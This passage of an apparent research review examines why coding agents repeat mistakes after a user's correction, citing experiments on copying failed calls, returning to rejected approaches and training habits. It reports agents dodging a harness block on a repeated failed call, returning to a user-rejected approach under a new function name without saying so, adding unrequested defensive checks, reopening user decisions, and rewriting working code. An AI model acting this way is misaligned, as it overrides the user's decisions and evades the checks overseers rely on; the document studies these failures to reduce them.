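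Other experiments on larger models leave out the correction. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues put the same wrong solution into a conversation five times as the model's own earlier answer, with no objection from the user. The average accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems fell by 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their history contains more of their own errors, and that larger models without extended reasoning are no less affected. These results apply more closely to cases where the user hasn't noticed the mistake than to cases where the user has corrected it.

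### Remedies tested on a small agent

Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 simulated office tasks, with up to six steps each, and compared ways of handling a failed call. An exact repeat is a failed call identical to one that had already failed in the same run.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 10 of 24 |
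| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 14 of 24 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 8 of 24 |
| Keep the record but block the exact text | 8% | 12% | 10 of 24 |
| Use both the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 8 of 24 |
| Delete the failed step and try again | 80% | 67% | 8 of 24 |

**Describing the failure.** The harness replaces the failed call with a note giving the tool's name and the type of error, such as a badly formatted argument. In the tests on prepared mistakes, this removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 failed worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from removing the text of the call. In the free runs, the drop from 31% to 16% could be due to chance. A description can also omit something the agent needs, such as the exact value it got wrong.

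Cheng and colleagues tried a similar approach with wrong drafts. The model first planned a solution without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that fit the plan. On code reasoning, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 54.9% to 62.9%, still well below the 75.8% it scored without a draft.

The harness stops the model from completing any call whose exact text has already failed. This clearly reduced exact repeats, but the 8% figure makes the block look more effective than it was. In one run, the model had kept writing the same faulty `write_file` call. With the block on, it wrote that call again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. This counted as a new call, though the model had not corrected anything.

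This kind of block requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which users of commercial agents generally don't have. They can instead use a hook that refuses the command, which prevents the damage, but the refused command normally stays in the transcript as one more copy for the model to imitate.

An instruction not to repeat mistakes made no detectable difference to the probability of a repeat in the prepared tests, and its effect on repeats in the free runs could be due to chance. It did raise the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the increase, but the instruction is easy to add and seems worth including even if it doesn't stop the copying.

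### Bans that name the banned thing

Gumaan suggests that the instruction failed because a ban has to name the text it forbids. But the instruction in the experiment refers only to "a call that has already failed" without naming the text, so the result doesn't test this explanation.

Other studies do test what happens when a model is told not to say something. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) asks questions while forbidding the obvious answer, such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". When models used the forbidden word anyway, the ban had lowered its probability much less than when they obeyed, or not at all, and sometimes had raised it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention something made the idea more accessible to it right afterwards. The effect was stronger when longer or meaningful text followed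 the ban.

These tests are harder than most corrections because the forbidden word is the answer to the question, whereas the agent in the npm session has a good alternative, pnpm. Still, "use pnpm for every install" gives the same instruction as "never use npm" without mentioning npm again. The earlier `npm install` stays in the transcript either way, so rewording probably helps only modestly. Some bans, such as "don't touch the production database", also have no alternative to name.

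### Clean restart compared with continuing

Deleting the failed attempt produced by far the most repeats in Gumaan's free runs, even though it removes the text that the model might copy. The agent used greedy decoding, which always gives the same output for the same context. Deleting the failed step restored the context that had produced the faulty call, so the model produced it again. The 80% repeat rate is almost the highest possible, because a run with six identical failures contains five repeats, or 83%.

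This is consistent with the prepared tests, where the faulty call was unlikely before the attempt. Gumaan chose the mistakes in those tests, whereas in the free runs the model made its own, and these are usually mistakes it was already fairly likely to make.

Many agents choose tokens with some randomness, so a restart may turn out differently. But if the model has a 70% chance of making a mistake in a given context, that chance is still 70% when it returns to the same context. Restarting with the correction added can lower that chance, because the model has new information and no failed command to copy.

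| What the user does after the first `npm install` | Failed command in context | Correction in context |
|---|---|---|
| Continues and adds "use pnpm" | Yes | Yes |
| Rewinds and resends the same request | No | No |
| Rewinds and adds "use pnpm" to the request | No | Yes |

None of the restart experiments here tests the third option with a user's correction, though it seems best in theory. They mostly compare the first two options, without any correction, and their results are mixed.

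*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues for clearing the context before a retry. If attempts were independent, agents should have solved 98.6% of a set of coding tasks within three attempts, but they solved 81.2%. Yang's model attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context, which make the error rate per step 7.1 times as high. Differences between tasks could also produce the gap. Suppose an agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. If we assumed its attempts were independent, we would predict that it solves 99.2% within three attempts, but it would solve only 80%, even with a clean context each time.

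*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested restarts on issues from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. Clearing the conversation while keeping the edited files didn't help the agent solve more issues. Also restoring the original files appeared to raise one model's solve rate by 2.3 percentage points, though that gain depended on a single attempt, and lowered another model's by 42.3 points. A restart discards useful work and leaves fewer steps to finish the job.

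Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, stopped coding runs that seemed likely to fail and started again in a fresh conversation. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted from nothing, and 71.8% when it could inspect the old edits after restarting and choose whether to apply them. Letting the model reuse old edits needs care after a user's correction, because they may contain the code the user rejected.

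Cleaning up the conversation can also make an agent less accurate if the mistake is still on disk. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, one square at a time. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value. The models got 50% of the next two or three unfinished squares right with the original history, but only 44% when the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value.

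Deleting the record with a rewind may do less harm than falsifying it. Still, a user who rewinds past a shell command should check the files or mention any remaining changes in the new request.

### How far the results apply to users' corrections

In the test most like a user's correction, Pakhomov and colleagues left the wrong entry in the history and added a user message that identified it and gave the right value. The models then got 66% of the squares right, compared with 51% after a message of the same length with no useful content. Recent large models can therefore benefit from a correction while the mistake is still in the history, although this experiment didn't measure how often they repeated the old value.

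In a further experiment, a message that only pointed out the error made no clear difference, while one that gave only the correct value raised the score by almost 12 points. This suggests that "use pnpm" is a much better correction than "that's wrong". About three-quarters of the improvement came from the square that the message named.

Unlike a user's objection, a tool error can be a good reason to try again. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with tasks in which the agent had just added a row to a database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs when the history contained a false failure message, compared with 4% when it contained a correct success message. Retrying was a sensible response to the false message. A user who writes "don't do that" gives the model no such reason to retry, so studies of tool errors may overstate how often agents repeat a mistake after a clear correction.

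Some of the remedies are harder to use when the correction comes late. A tool reports an error at once, so the harness can replace the failed call before anything else depends on it. A user may object to code twenty steps later, when the agent has already quoted, edited and built on it. The harness would then need to work out which text the user had rejected and replace every copy, which would be difficult. Changing early parts of the transcript would also make the servers reprocess everything that follows.

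Copying explains failed uptake better than it explains many later lapses. Just after turn 6 of the npm session, the agent's only example of an install uses npm. By turn 40, the transcript also contains two correct and more recent installs with pnpm, so copying should now favor pnpm. If the agent still runs `npm install`, the command may have come from elsewhere in the context, such as a README file the agent has just read, or from the model's training.

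## Returning to an approach the user rejected

In what this report calls cycling, an agent proposes approach A, the user rejects it, approach B fails, and the agent returns to A. The agent often writes new code with a new name, so it can return to the rejected approach without copying any of the rejected code. It follows the correction while it works on B and lapses only when it returns to A.

In an invented session, a program keeps the day's orders in a CSV file, one per line. One thread of the program writes the file while a second thread reads it to add up the sales. Occasionally the second thread opens the file when the first is halfway through writing a line, and crashes. This is a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of two operations.

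| Turn | What happens | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Agent wraps the read in a loop that tries again after an error (A) | Pass |
| 4 | User writes "No retries, fix the race itself" | |
| 6 | Agent adds a lock, so that only one thread can use the file at a time (B) | One test hangs |
| 9 | Agent removes the lock and writes `load_when_ready()`, which waits 50 milliseconds after an error and reads again (A) | Pass |

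The user had a good reason to reject retries. If the writer has paused between two lines, the unfinished file looks like a complete file with fewer orders. The reader gets no error, so it doesn't retry, and the total is too low. The function from turn 9 has the same flaw.

### Loops that look similar

Resubmitting identical text is easier to recognize than cycling, and it may just mean that the objection never reached the agent. In *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, the agent proposed an identical diff after the user commented on the first one. When the user asked about the comments, the agent searched for them for 10 to 15 turns and found nothing.

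Agents also get stuck in loops when the user hasn't rejected anything. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) attributes 26 of 257 unresolved agent cases to retries without progress. In *Endless loop correcting, never seeking user input*, a user of the Cursor editor describes an agent that tried six times to fix a Windows batch file without asking for help.

Repeating a failed call is sometimes correct, because a temporary fault may be gone by the next attempt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests a harness that automatically retries certain queries after a connection or input/output error, at most twice, with waits of one and two seconds.

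### Why the agent goes back

Returning to a rejected approach makes sense as the result of a search. The agent has a few approaches to try, and it usually judges them by whether the tests pass. In the invented session, A passes and B doesn't. The tests don't measure what the user objected to, and the user never wrote down the reason.

Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, describe such choices with a formula. The probability of choosing option *e* is

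p(e) ∝ w(e) · exp(−λ · r(e))

Here *w* is how attractive an option is apart from any rejection, *r* is 1 if the user has rejected it and 0 otherwise, and λ is how strongly a rejection counts against it. Suppose A has a weight of 20, B has 4, and all other options together have 1. If the user has rejected A and λ is 2, A's weight falls to about 2.7, and the agent chooses A 35% of the time. If B then fails and its weight drops to zero, the probability of choosing A rises to 73%, even though λ is unchanged.

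In one experiment, three open-weight models tried to improve a phone-operating agent by choosing from 40 named changes to its setup. The harness kept a change only if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points, and the models could read which recent changes it had rejected. When the researchers prepared the list of rejected changes, mostly at random, the models chose a rejected one in 5 of 180 cases (3%). In the models' own runs, they did so in 329 of 924 cases (36%).

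The results probably differ because the rejected changes in those runs were the models' own earlier choices, which the models still favored when the researchers removed the history. An agent may therefore easily avoid rejected approaches in a test but still return to one it favors in real work.

The rate varied widely between models. Mistral-Small-3.2 made 215 of the 329 repeated choices. In a separate comparison, a model with extended reasoning returned to a rejected change in 2 of 40 situations, compared with 18 of 40 for a version without it. Leading models may therefore do much better. But these changes were rejected because of low accuracy scores, so repeating one had no benefit. When a user rejects code that passes its tests, the agent has more reason to return to it.

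Agents also tend to consider few alternatives. *DivAlgo* (2026) found that 24 models tended toward the more popular human solution to a programming problem, so pooling their answers added less variety than prompting one model well. Even patches that look different may share an idea. *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* (2026) gives the example of several fixes for a crash that are all based on the assumption that the same check is missing.

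An agent may overlook an alternative even after coming across it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed solutions where agents would find them. In more than 96% of the SWE-bench runs where an agent found the solution but didn't use it, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution.

Agents are also reluctant to start over on larger projects. In both case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reran experiments in response to criticism but never abandoned their overall approach, despite consistently negative reviews from AI reviewers. They could have restarted by handing the problem to a subagent with a clean context, but they rarely did.

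The reasons for a rejection are often missing from the code and its tests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) cites an analysis of 92 rejected code contributions that Claude Code wrote. Most were rejected for reasons related to the project, such as a preference for another solution or the size of the change, rather than for faulty code.

Even a record of a failed attempt may not include why it failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which the player moves screws into a few free holes to release boards. A move that releases nothing uses up a hole, and a player with no holes left is stuck. After GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck, the researchers had it restart either with no memory of the attempt, with the full history, or with its own summary. Across these conditions, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end, and having the full history didn't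 help.

All 24 summaries listed problems such as an unregistered click as the cause of failure. None mentioned that the holes had run out, and 15 included instructions to continue the failed attempt on the next try. No user had explained the problem to the model, so this case is harder than one with a clear correction. It is similar to a case where an agent knows only that the user said no.

### Revisions that miss the feedback

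*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models revise their work. In most tests, a model had up to five attempts at a task and could read its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. On two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted unchanged code.

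A model can change its answer without doing what the feedback asked. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 842 revisions from coding, instruction-following and specialist reasoning tasks as meeting none (22%), some (34%) or all (44%) of the outstanding requests in the feedback. Another Claude model assigned the same labels to 80% of a sample, but no human labeled these revisions.

In one example, Qwen3 Coder Flash came close to cycling. The tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. The task description had left out that name by mistake, but the feedback revealed it. The model submitted the same code in its first three attempts. On the fourth, it identified the mismatch but kept the wrong name and introduced a new error. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Sonnet 4.6, given the same feedback, renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

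In another example, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs that was supposed to decline unrelated questions. When told it had answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, it kept answering and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions. Like the agent that renames a retry loop, it changed a part that nobody had objected to.

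A revision can also bring back a problem that an earlier revision fixed. When GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast against 18 requirements, it met the requirement about generalizations on its second attempt, failed it on the third and fourth, and met it again on the fifth but broke another requirement.

The feedback in these tests came from graders, models or test results rather than users. Yen and colleagues also didn't count how often a model returned to an earlier approach, so the 22% only measures missed feedback.

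### When going back is right

If B fails, whether the agent is justified in returning to A depends on why the user rejected A. Suppose the user chose a lock over retries. If they only thought the lock would be simpler, their objection to retries no longer holds once the lock turns out to be complicated. But if they rejected retries because retries can produce wrong totals, that objection still applies after the lock fails.

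In the invented session, B failed because the writer already held the lock when it called a function that requested it again, which made the program hang. A reentrant lock, which the same thread can take twice, would solve this. Because the failure came from a bug in the agent's code, it is little evidence of whether a lock is the right approach.

Suppose instead that the test failed because a supplier's program also writes the file and ignores the lock. No lock inside the project can then prevent the race. Writing to a temporary file and swapping it in when complete would be a good solution, but the project can't make the supplier's program do that. Rereading the file until it stops changing may now be the best option.

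Even then, the rejection stands until the user withdraws it. The agent should remind the user that they rejected A, explain what has changed and ask before going ahead. For example, it could write: "You ruled out retries earlier, but the supplier's program also writes this file and ignores our lock. Can I reread the file until its size stops changing, or would you rather ask the supplier to change their program?" If the user is away, the agent can work on another part of the task until they reply.

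Models' explanations may not mention that a choice repeats a rejected approach. Two AI annotators examined the explanations for 30 of the repeated choices in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They found that only two or three presented the choice as a retry, while more than half cited a failed test item and offered the rejected change as a fix.

### Keeping a record of rejected approaches

The remedy with the most direct evidence is a list of rejected approaches that the agent reads before each proposal. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a sentence naming the changes that the harness had already adopted or rejected reduced repeated choices from 30% to 9%, although most of that information was already in the history. Adding "Do not propose any of them" reduced the rate to 3%, but this drop could be due to chance. Listing the same names without saying that the changes had been adopted or rejected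 made little difference.

A harness could go further and block rejected options, as a tabu list does in a search algorithm. That works when every option has a fixed name. In ordinary code, an agent could get past a ban on `retry_read()` by writing the same retry logic in a function called `load_when_ready()`, so each entry has to describe the rejected approach.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rejected approach | Reading the file again after an error, including by waiting or polling |
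| Reason | An unfinished file can load without an error and give a wrong total |
| Reconsider if | A program outside this project writes the file |
| Tried since | A lock, which hung because the writer requested it twice; a reentrant lock is still untested |

The entry describes the rejected code without quoting it, because the agent might copy quoted code. The last row keeps the agent from ruling out all locks because one was faulty.

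Users can help by explaining why they reject an approach. On Yen and colleagues' specialist reasoning tasks, models fixed 74% of the requirements they had initially failed when the critic giving feedback had the grading criteria, compared with 37% when it didn't. Telling the model only that it had failed was no better than having it try again from scratch.

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a useful step in which a research agent must mark each record of a past failure as adopted or rejected, and justify the decision, before starting an experiment. A separate agent writes the records, to reduce the bias of an agent assessing its own work. When a record describes an approach the user rejected, the agent should need the user's permission to overrule it, not just a justification.

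However, a record of failures doesn't reliably lead to better code. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini retry 181 failed bug fixes. Plain retries succeeded 29.8% of the time. Adding a record of the failure raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the type of record, but any of these gains could be due to chance. A lesson written by the model did no better than the transcript of the failed attempt. None of the records contained a user's objection, so the study doesn't test the kind of list described here.

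### Turning the objection into a test

A test can let the agent check its work against the user's objection. For the CSV file, the test would pause the writer between two lines, start the reader and then let the writer finish. The reader should return either the complete old file or the complete new one. Both retry functions would fail because they return the unfinished file without detecting that it is incomplete, while a working lock would pass.

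Detailed test results can help a lot. On one of Yen and colleagues' coding benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 33% of tasks within five attempts when it was told only that its code had failed, and 89% when it was given details of the failed tests. Qwen3 Coder Flash improved only from 33% to 46%.

Some objections are harder to test. In *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, the developer who kept finding fixed reply templates had Codex inspect the project. Codex found that several documents already contained the rule against them, but no check covered every way to break it. The developer planned to add automated scans for fixed replies, with a list of permitted exceptions. These scans may still miss new variants, and an objection such as "this is too complicated" may have no useful test.

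### Limiting attempts before asking

A limit on failed attempts gives the user a chance to intervene before the agent runs out of alternatives and returns to the rejected approach. In the Cursor thread about the batch file, a staff member suggested a rule telling the agent to ask for guidance after three attempts, but noted that some users prefer it to keep trying.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) offers some support for a low limit. Most of the models tested, which are now outdated, lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts at short programming problems. However, the problems left after each attempt are usually the harder ones, which could explain part of the decline.

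Newer models sometimes benefit from more attempts. On 30 of Yen and colleagues' specialist reasoning tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 27% after three attempts and 47% after four. This was its largest gain, and a limit of three attempts would have prevented it.

Counting visible failures can also reveal a problem too late. In *Failure as a Process*, half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of failure by about step 16.

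*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes guidance to stop after a few failed attempts and diagnose the cause, but also to switch strategy at once if an edit fails in the same way again. Switching is risky when the agent's only other strategy is the one the user rejected. In the invented session, the agent switched and went back to retries, when diagnosing the hang would have led to a working lock. A better rule for cycling is to ask the user whenever the next proposal is on the rejected list, even if only one alternative has failed.

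## Coding habits from training that override a correction

An agent sometimes repeats a mistake because the model writes it by default. A training prior is what the model tends to write because of its training, before anything in the context changes that tendency. Suppose a library has always loaded data with `load(path)`, and its latest version replaces that call with `open_table(path)`. The model's training data may contain thousands of programs that use `load`, while the user's correction, "`load` is gone, use `open_table`", is a single line in the context.

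### How a correction can work most of the time

Suppose that without a correction, the model would write `load` 1,000 times for every time it wrote `open_table`. The odds of the new call are then 1 to 1,000. A correction multiplies those odds by some factor *K*:

odds of the new call after the correction = K × odds of the new call before it

If K is 20,000, the new odds are 20 to 1, so the agent follows the correction 20 times out of 21. A user who checks the next call or two will probably think the problem is solved. But if the agent needs the call 20 times, and each occasion is independent, it has a 62% chance of writing `load` at least once.

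The same correction has very different results against habits of different strength:

| Odds in favor of the old call before the correction | Chance of the old call each time afterwards | Chance of at least one lapse in 20 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 4.8% | 62% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 33% | Over 99% |

This could explain why an agent reliably follows one of a user's rules but keeps breaking another that the user worded just as clearly. Real occasions aren't independent, though, because each correct call leaves an example in the project that makes the next correct call more likely. The correction, meanwhile, may have less effect as the transcript grows.

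### Telling a model that an interface has changed

A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers and the inputs they accept. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a description of an API that differs from the one they learned. They collected 270 changes from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas. In 45 cases the library retired a function and recommended another, in 128 it modified a function, and in 97 it added one. All the changes came from versions released after December 2023, and the 11 models were trained on data from before then.

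For each change, each model had to write a short program showing how to use the new API. The prompt contained either a brief description of the change or that description plus full documentation, including the function's parameters and usage notes. In another version, the researchers also asked the model to reason first and check its program afterwards. They used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each program adopted the change at least in part, then ran the programs that did.

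| What the prompt contained | Programs that adopted the change | Adopting programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 75% | 43% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% |
| Description, documentation, reasoning and self-check | 95% | 74% |

The retired functions most resemble a user's correction. One description says that SciPy has removed `scipy.histogram` and that the model should use `numpy.histogram` directly. Given only such descriptions, the models adopted the replacement 59% of the time on average. Adding the documentation raised this to 95%. A user who writes "use `open_table` instead" may therefore get much better results by also explaining how `open_table` works.

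Even with the fullest prompt, 195 of the 2,970 programs didn't adopt the change at all. Of these, 32 used just the old API, 24 mixed old and new, and 82 ignored the change in some other way. Some of those 82 also look like habit. In one, GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` function and used `unique_values` as a variable name. Old habits would account for about 2% of all 2,970 programs if none of the 82 were due to habit, and about 5% if all were.

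Far more programs, 781, adopted the change but failed to run. Almost half of these had errors unrelated to the API, such as faulty syntax. About a quarter used the wrong parameters, possibly because the model recalled the old version or misread the new one. So when the prompt included the correct interface, the models' main problem was using it properly, and clear reversions to the old call were fairly rare.

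The models are also old and mostly small. GPT-4o mini, the strongest, adopted 99% of the changes when it had the documentation.

### Telling a model that Python has removed a function

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) created a more direct conflict between the prompt and what a model had learned. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve short Python problems. They then picked a function or operator from each solution, told the model that Python had removed it, and posed the same problem again. Some prompts also named a replacement that worked identically, formed by adding `new_` to the old name.

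The table shows how often the models kept using what they had learned.

| What the prompt said | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python has removed this function | 95% | 84% | 83% |
| Python has replaced this function with another | 83% | 76% | 52% |
| Python has removed this operator | 95% | 92% | 89% |

The middle row leaves out programs that used both functions. They made up another 14% of the largest model's answers.

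These rates probably overstate how often a model would ignore a real correction. A user's correction is usually true, and ignoring it usually causes a problem, but these statements were false. Python has not removed its basic operators, so code that uses them still works. About three-quarters of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the first kind of prompt used the "removed" function and passed the original tests.

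A second experiment supports the idea that stronger habits are harder to override. Bae and colleagues gave the models false statements about capital cities and winners of Olympic events, then asked about the same facts. With a plain false statement, the largest model kept its learned answer 99% of the time for capitals but only 9% for Olympic winners. Capitals presumably appear far more often in training data. The effect of model size is less clear, because larger models were more likely to keep their learned answers about capitals but less likely to keep using a function that the prompt had ruled out.

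**Detecting the conflict.** Bae and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal signals can be used to tell if an answer follows the prompt or learned knowledge. They recorded the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and updates, at the first token of the answer. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, on these numbers to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

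Probes trained and tested on code were almost 100% accurate in most layers. However, half of the statements in the code dataset were true and half conflicted with what the model had learned, so the probe may partly have detected the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on the factual questions and tested on code was close to 50% accurate in most layers, which is chance. Its accuracy reached 80.65% in the best layer of the largest model, but that figure is inflated because it was the highest of 32 layers.

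The researchers used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it writes. They calculated how the residual stream typically differed between prompts with and without a conflict, and used the probe to turn that difference into a direction. They then added or subtracted that direction to push the model toward its learned knowledge or the prompt.

Pushing the largest model toward the prompt changed only 10.5% of the answers that hadn't already followed it on one set of programming problems, and 5.7% on the other. Pushing the model toward learned knowledge worked better, changing 26.1% and 20.0%. The method is too weak to be useful for enforcing corrections, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents don't have.

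### What newer models do

There appears to be no direct replication of either study on current models, but two related experiments point in different directions.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about different versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on APIs that had changed between versions than on APIs that hadn't. When a model chose the wrong function, it tended to choose a common one that works in most versions. Such code often runs, so the agent gets no error message.

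Adding a comment with the library's version number didn't improve accuracy. Describing what the missing function should do raised it by 10 to 20 points, though part of that gain may come from clarifying which function the test required. This suggests that "we're on version 2.1" is a poor correction if the model has no information about what changed in that version. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) found that examples of correct use were the most helpful single kind of guidance for unfamiliar APIs, and that exact interface details were especially useful for modified APIs.

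Current agents do much better when the correction is a simple choice they already know how to make. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Each agent added a feature to a small web application, and the researchers recorded how it handled one of six choices that don't affect whether the program works, such as whether an identifier is the number `1` or the text `"1"`.

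All four agents had the same defaults when the project had no relevant code to imitate, and they followed those defaults in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. So a habit can seem almost universal but disappear once the project contains a few examples of something else.

The researchers tested written rules against existing code on two of the choices. With neither a rule nor an example of the requested code, no run made the requested choice. With a rule that explicitly took precedence over the existing code, 59 of 60 runs made the choice and passed the tests. With an example but no rule, 38 of 60 did. For text identifiers, the rule conflicted with both the agents' default and every example in the project. In real open-source projects, adding a similar rule to the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 runs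 to 117 of 120.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents can follow written instructions too closely. When AGENTS.md was out of date, only about 4% of the choices that Claude Code and Codex made matched the project's existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the outdated file. Adding one sentence raised the share of matching choices to 91.4%.

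These results are strong evidence against the idea that current agents generally can't override their training. They are weaker evidence about lapses, because each run in Zhu and colleagues' study was a fresh session with one new feature. An agent that follows a rule in 59 of 60 such runs could still break it during a long session.

In McMillan's experiment, by contrast, Claude Code added the required comment to only about two-thirds of functions. That rule required an extra step each time, whereas Zhu and colleagues' rules changed how the agent did something it had to do anyway.

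### Comments, defensive checks and package managers

Training also affects style and working habits. Many developers complain about agents that explain every line in a comment, guard against errors that can't happen, or add fallback code that hides a failure.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions that go against common training practice, including requests for code without comments. Models scored between 62% and 86% on the English versions of these tasks. The scores don't show how often models added comments, because the tasks often contained other unusual requirements, such as making every variable name a single letter followed by a number.

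Defensive code has been a problem in much newer models too. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one fact that made a precaution unnecessary, such as the project's guarantee that a certain kind of invalid input could never reach the function.

| What the added fact established | Precaution without the fact | Precaution with the fact |
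|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else handles the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user wants only a certain amount of checking | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The agents responded much more to limits and decisions in the user's instructions than to evidence that a check was pointless. Even when the user had made a decision, the agents added precautions, reopened the decision or worked around it in about a fifth of runs. The instructions stated facts, such as "this is the final version", and never prohibited a precaution. An explicit "don't add a fallback" might work better, but the study doesn't test that.

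Stronger models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 took unnecessary precautions in 58.7% of runs that included the added fact, compared with 11.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers who reviewed a sample of successful runs said they would accept without changes 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions and 78% of the runs without them.

None of these studies tested package managers, but `npm install` is a plausible default because installation guides commonly use it and npm comes with Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that files already in the project could easily override or reinforce that default.

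### Habits from public code and habits from later training

A model first learns to predict text, including large amounts of public code. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. In coding, the reward often depends on whether the program passes its tests.

| Habit | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
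| Outdated functions and parameters | Public code | Fairly strong: models do worse on APIs that have changed, including models from several companies |
| Default package manager | Public code and installation guides | Plausible, but none of these studies tests it |
| Unwanted comments | Examples of good answers | Moderate at best: people who worked on training data describe the practice |
| Defensive checks and fallback code | Reinforcement learning | Indirect: the reward would favor them, and similar models differ greatly |

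Zhang and colleagues base their explanation of unwanted comments on their own work with annotation teams, which often required thorough comments and meaningful variable names. They didn't train one model on commented examples and another on uncommented ones, so they can't rule out public code as the cause, since it also contains many comments.

The LessWrong forum post *beware llms pathological guardrailing* gives the example of a function that reads a number from a database. If the query fails, the function logs a warning and returns 0. The program doesn't crash, so it is more likely to pass its tests, but the rest of the program handles the failure as if it were a real zero. A model rewarded during reinforcement learning for avoiding crashes and failed tests could learn to write code like this everywhere. The fixed reply templates that Codex kept bringing back might be an example of this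 habit.

Luo and colleagues' results fit this argument. Of the runs with unnecessary precautions, 92.7% still passed the tests, so a reward based only on tests would do little to discourage the habit. The large difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6 also suggests a cause other than public code, since models from the same company probably learn from much of the same code. But the models may differ in size and in how long they reason before acting, which could also affect how cautious they are.

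If another model assigns the reward, its preferences could also contribute to these habits. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automated judges with developers choosing between two pieces of code. In one example, the judge preferred the version with more protection against errors, while the developer preferred the simpler one. The judge also preferred fewer comments, so a reward based on its preferences wouldn't explain why models add too many. One example is weak evidence about judges in general, and the study doesn't show that any company used these judges for training.

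A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for unnecessary error handling and one without, and compare their code. Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning would also help.

### Testing the explanation on a corrected mistake

In the experiments above, the prompt mostly included the right information before the agent had made a mistake, so they don't show what happens after a user corrects one. A correction could be more effective than information given beforehand because the user can point to the specific mistake, or less effective because the model can copy the rejected code from the transcript.

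If training is the cause, the agent should repeat the mistake in new files where no rejected code is nearby, and in a fresh session that contains neither the mistake nor the correction. The mistake should be about as common in the original session as in the fresh one if the correction has lost all its effect, and less common if the correction still has some effect. If the agent is instead copying the rejected code, the mistake should be more common in the original session, because only that transcript contains the code.

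In the npm session, a tester would ask the agent for a new package 20 times under each of three conditions, always starting from the same copy of the project. The numbers here are invented to show how the results could differ.

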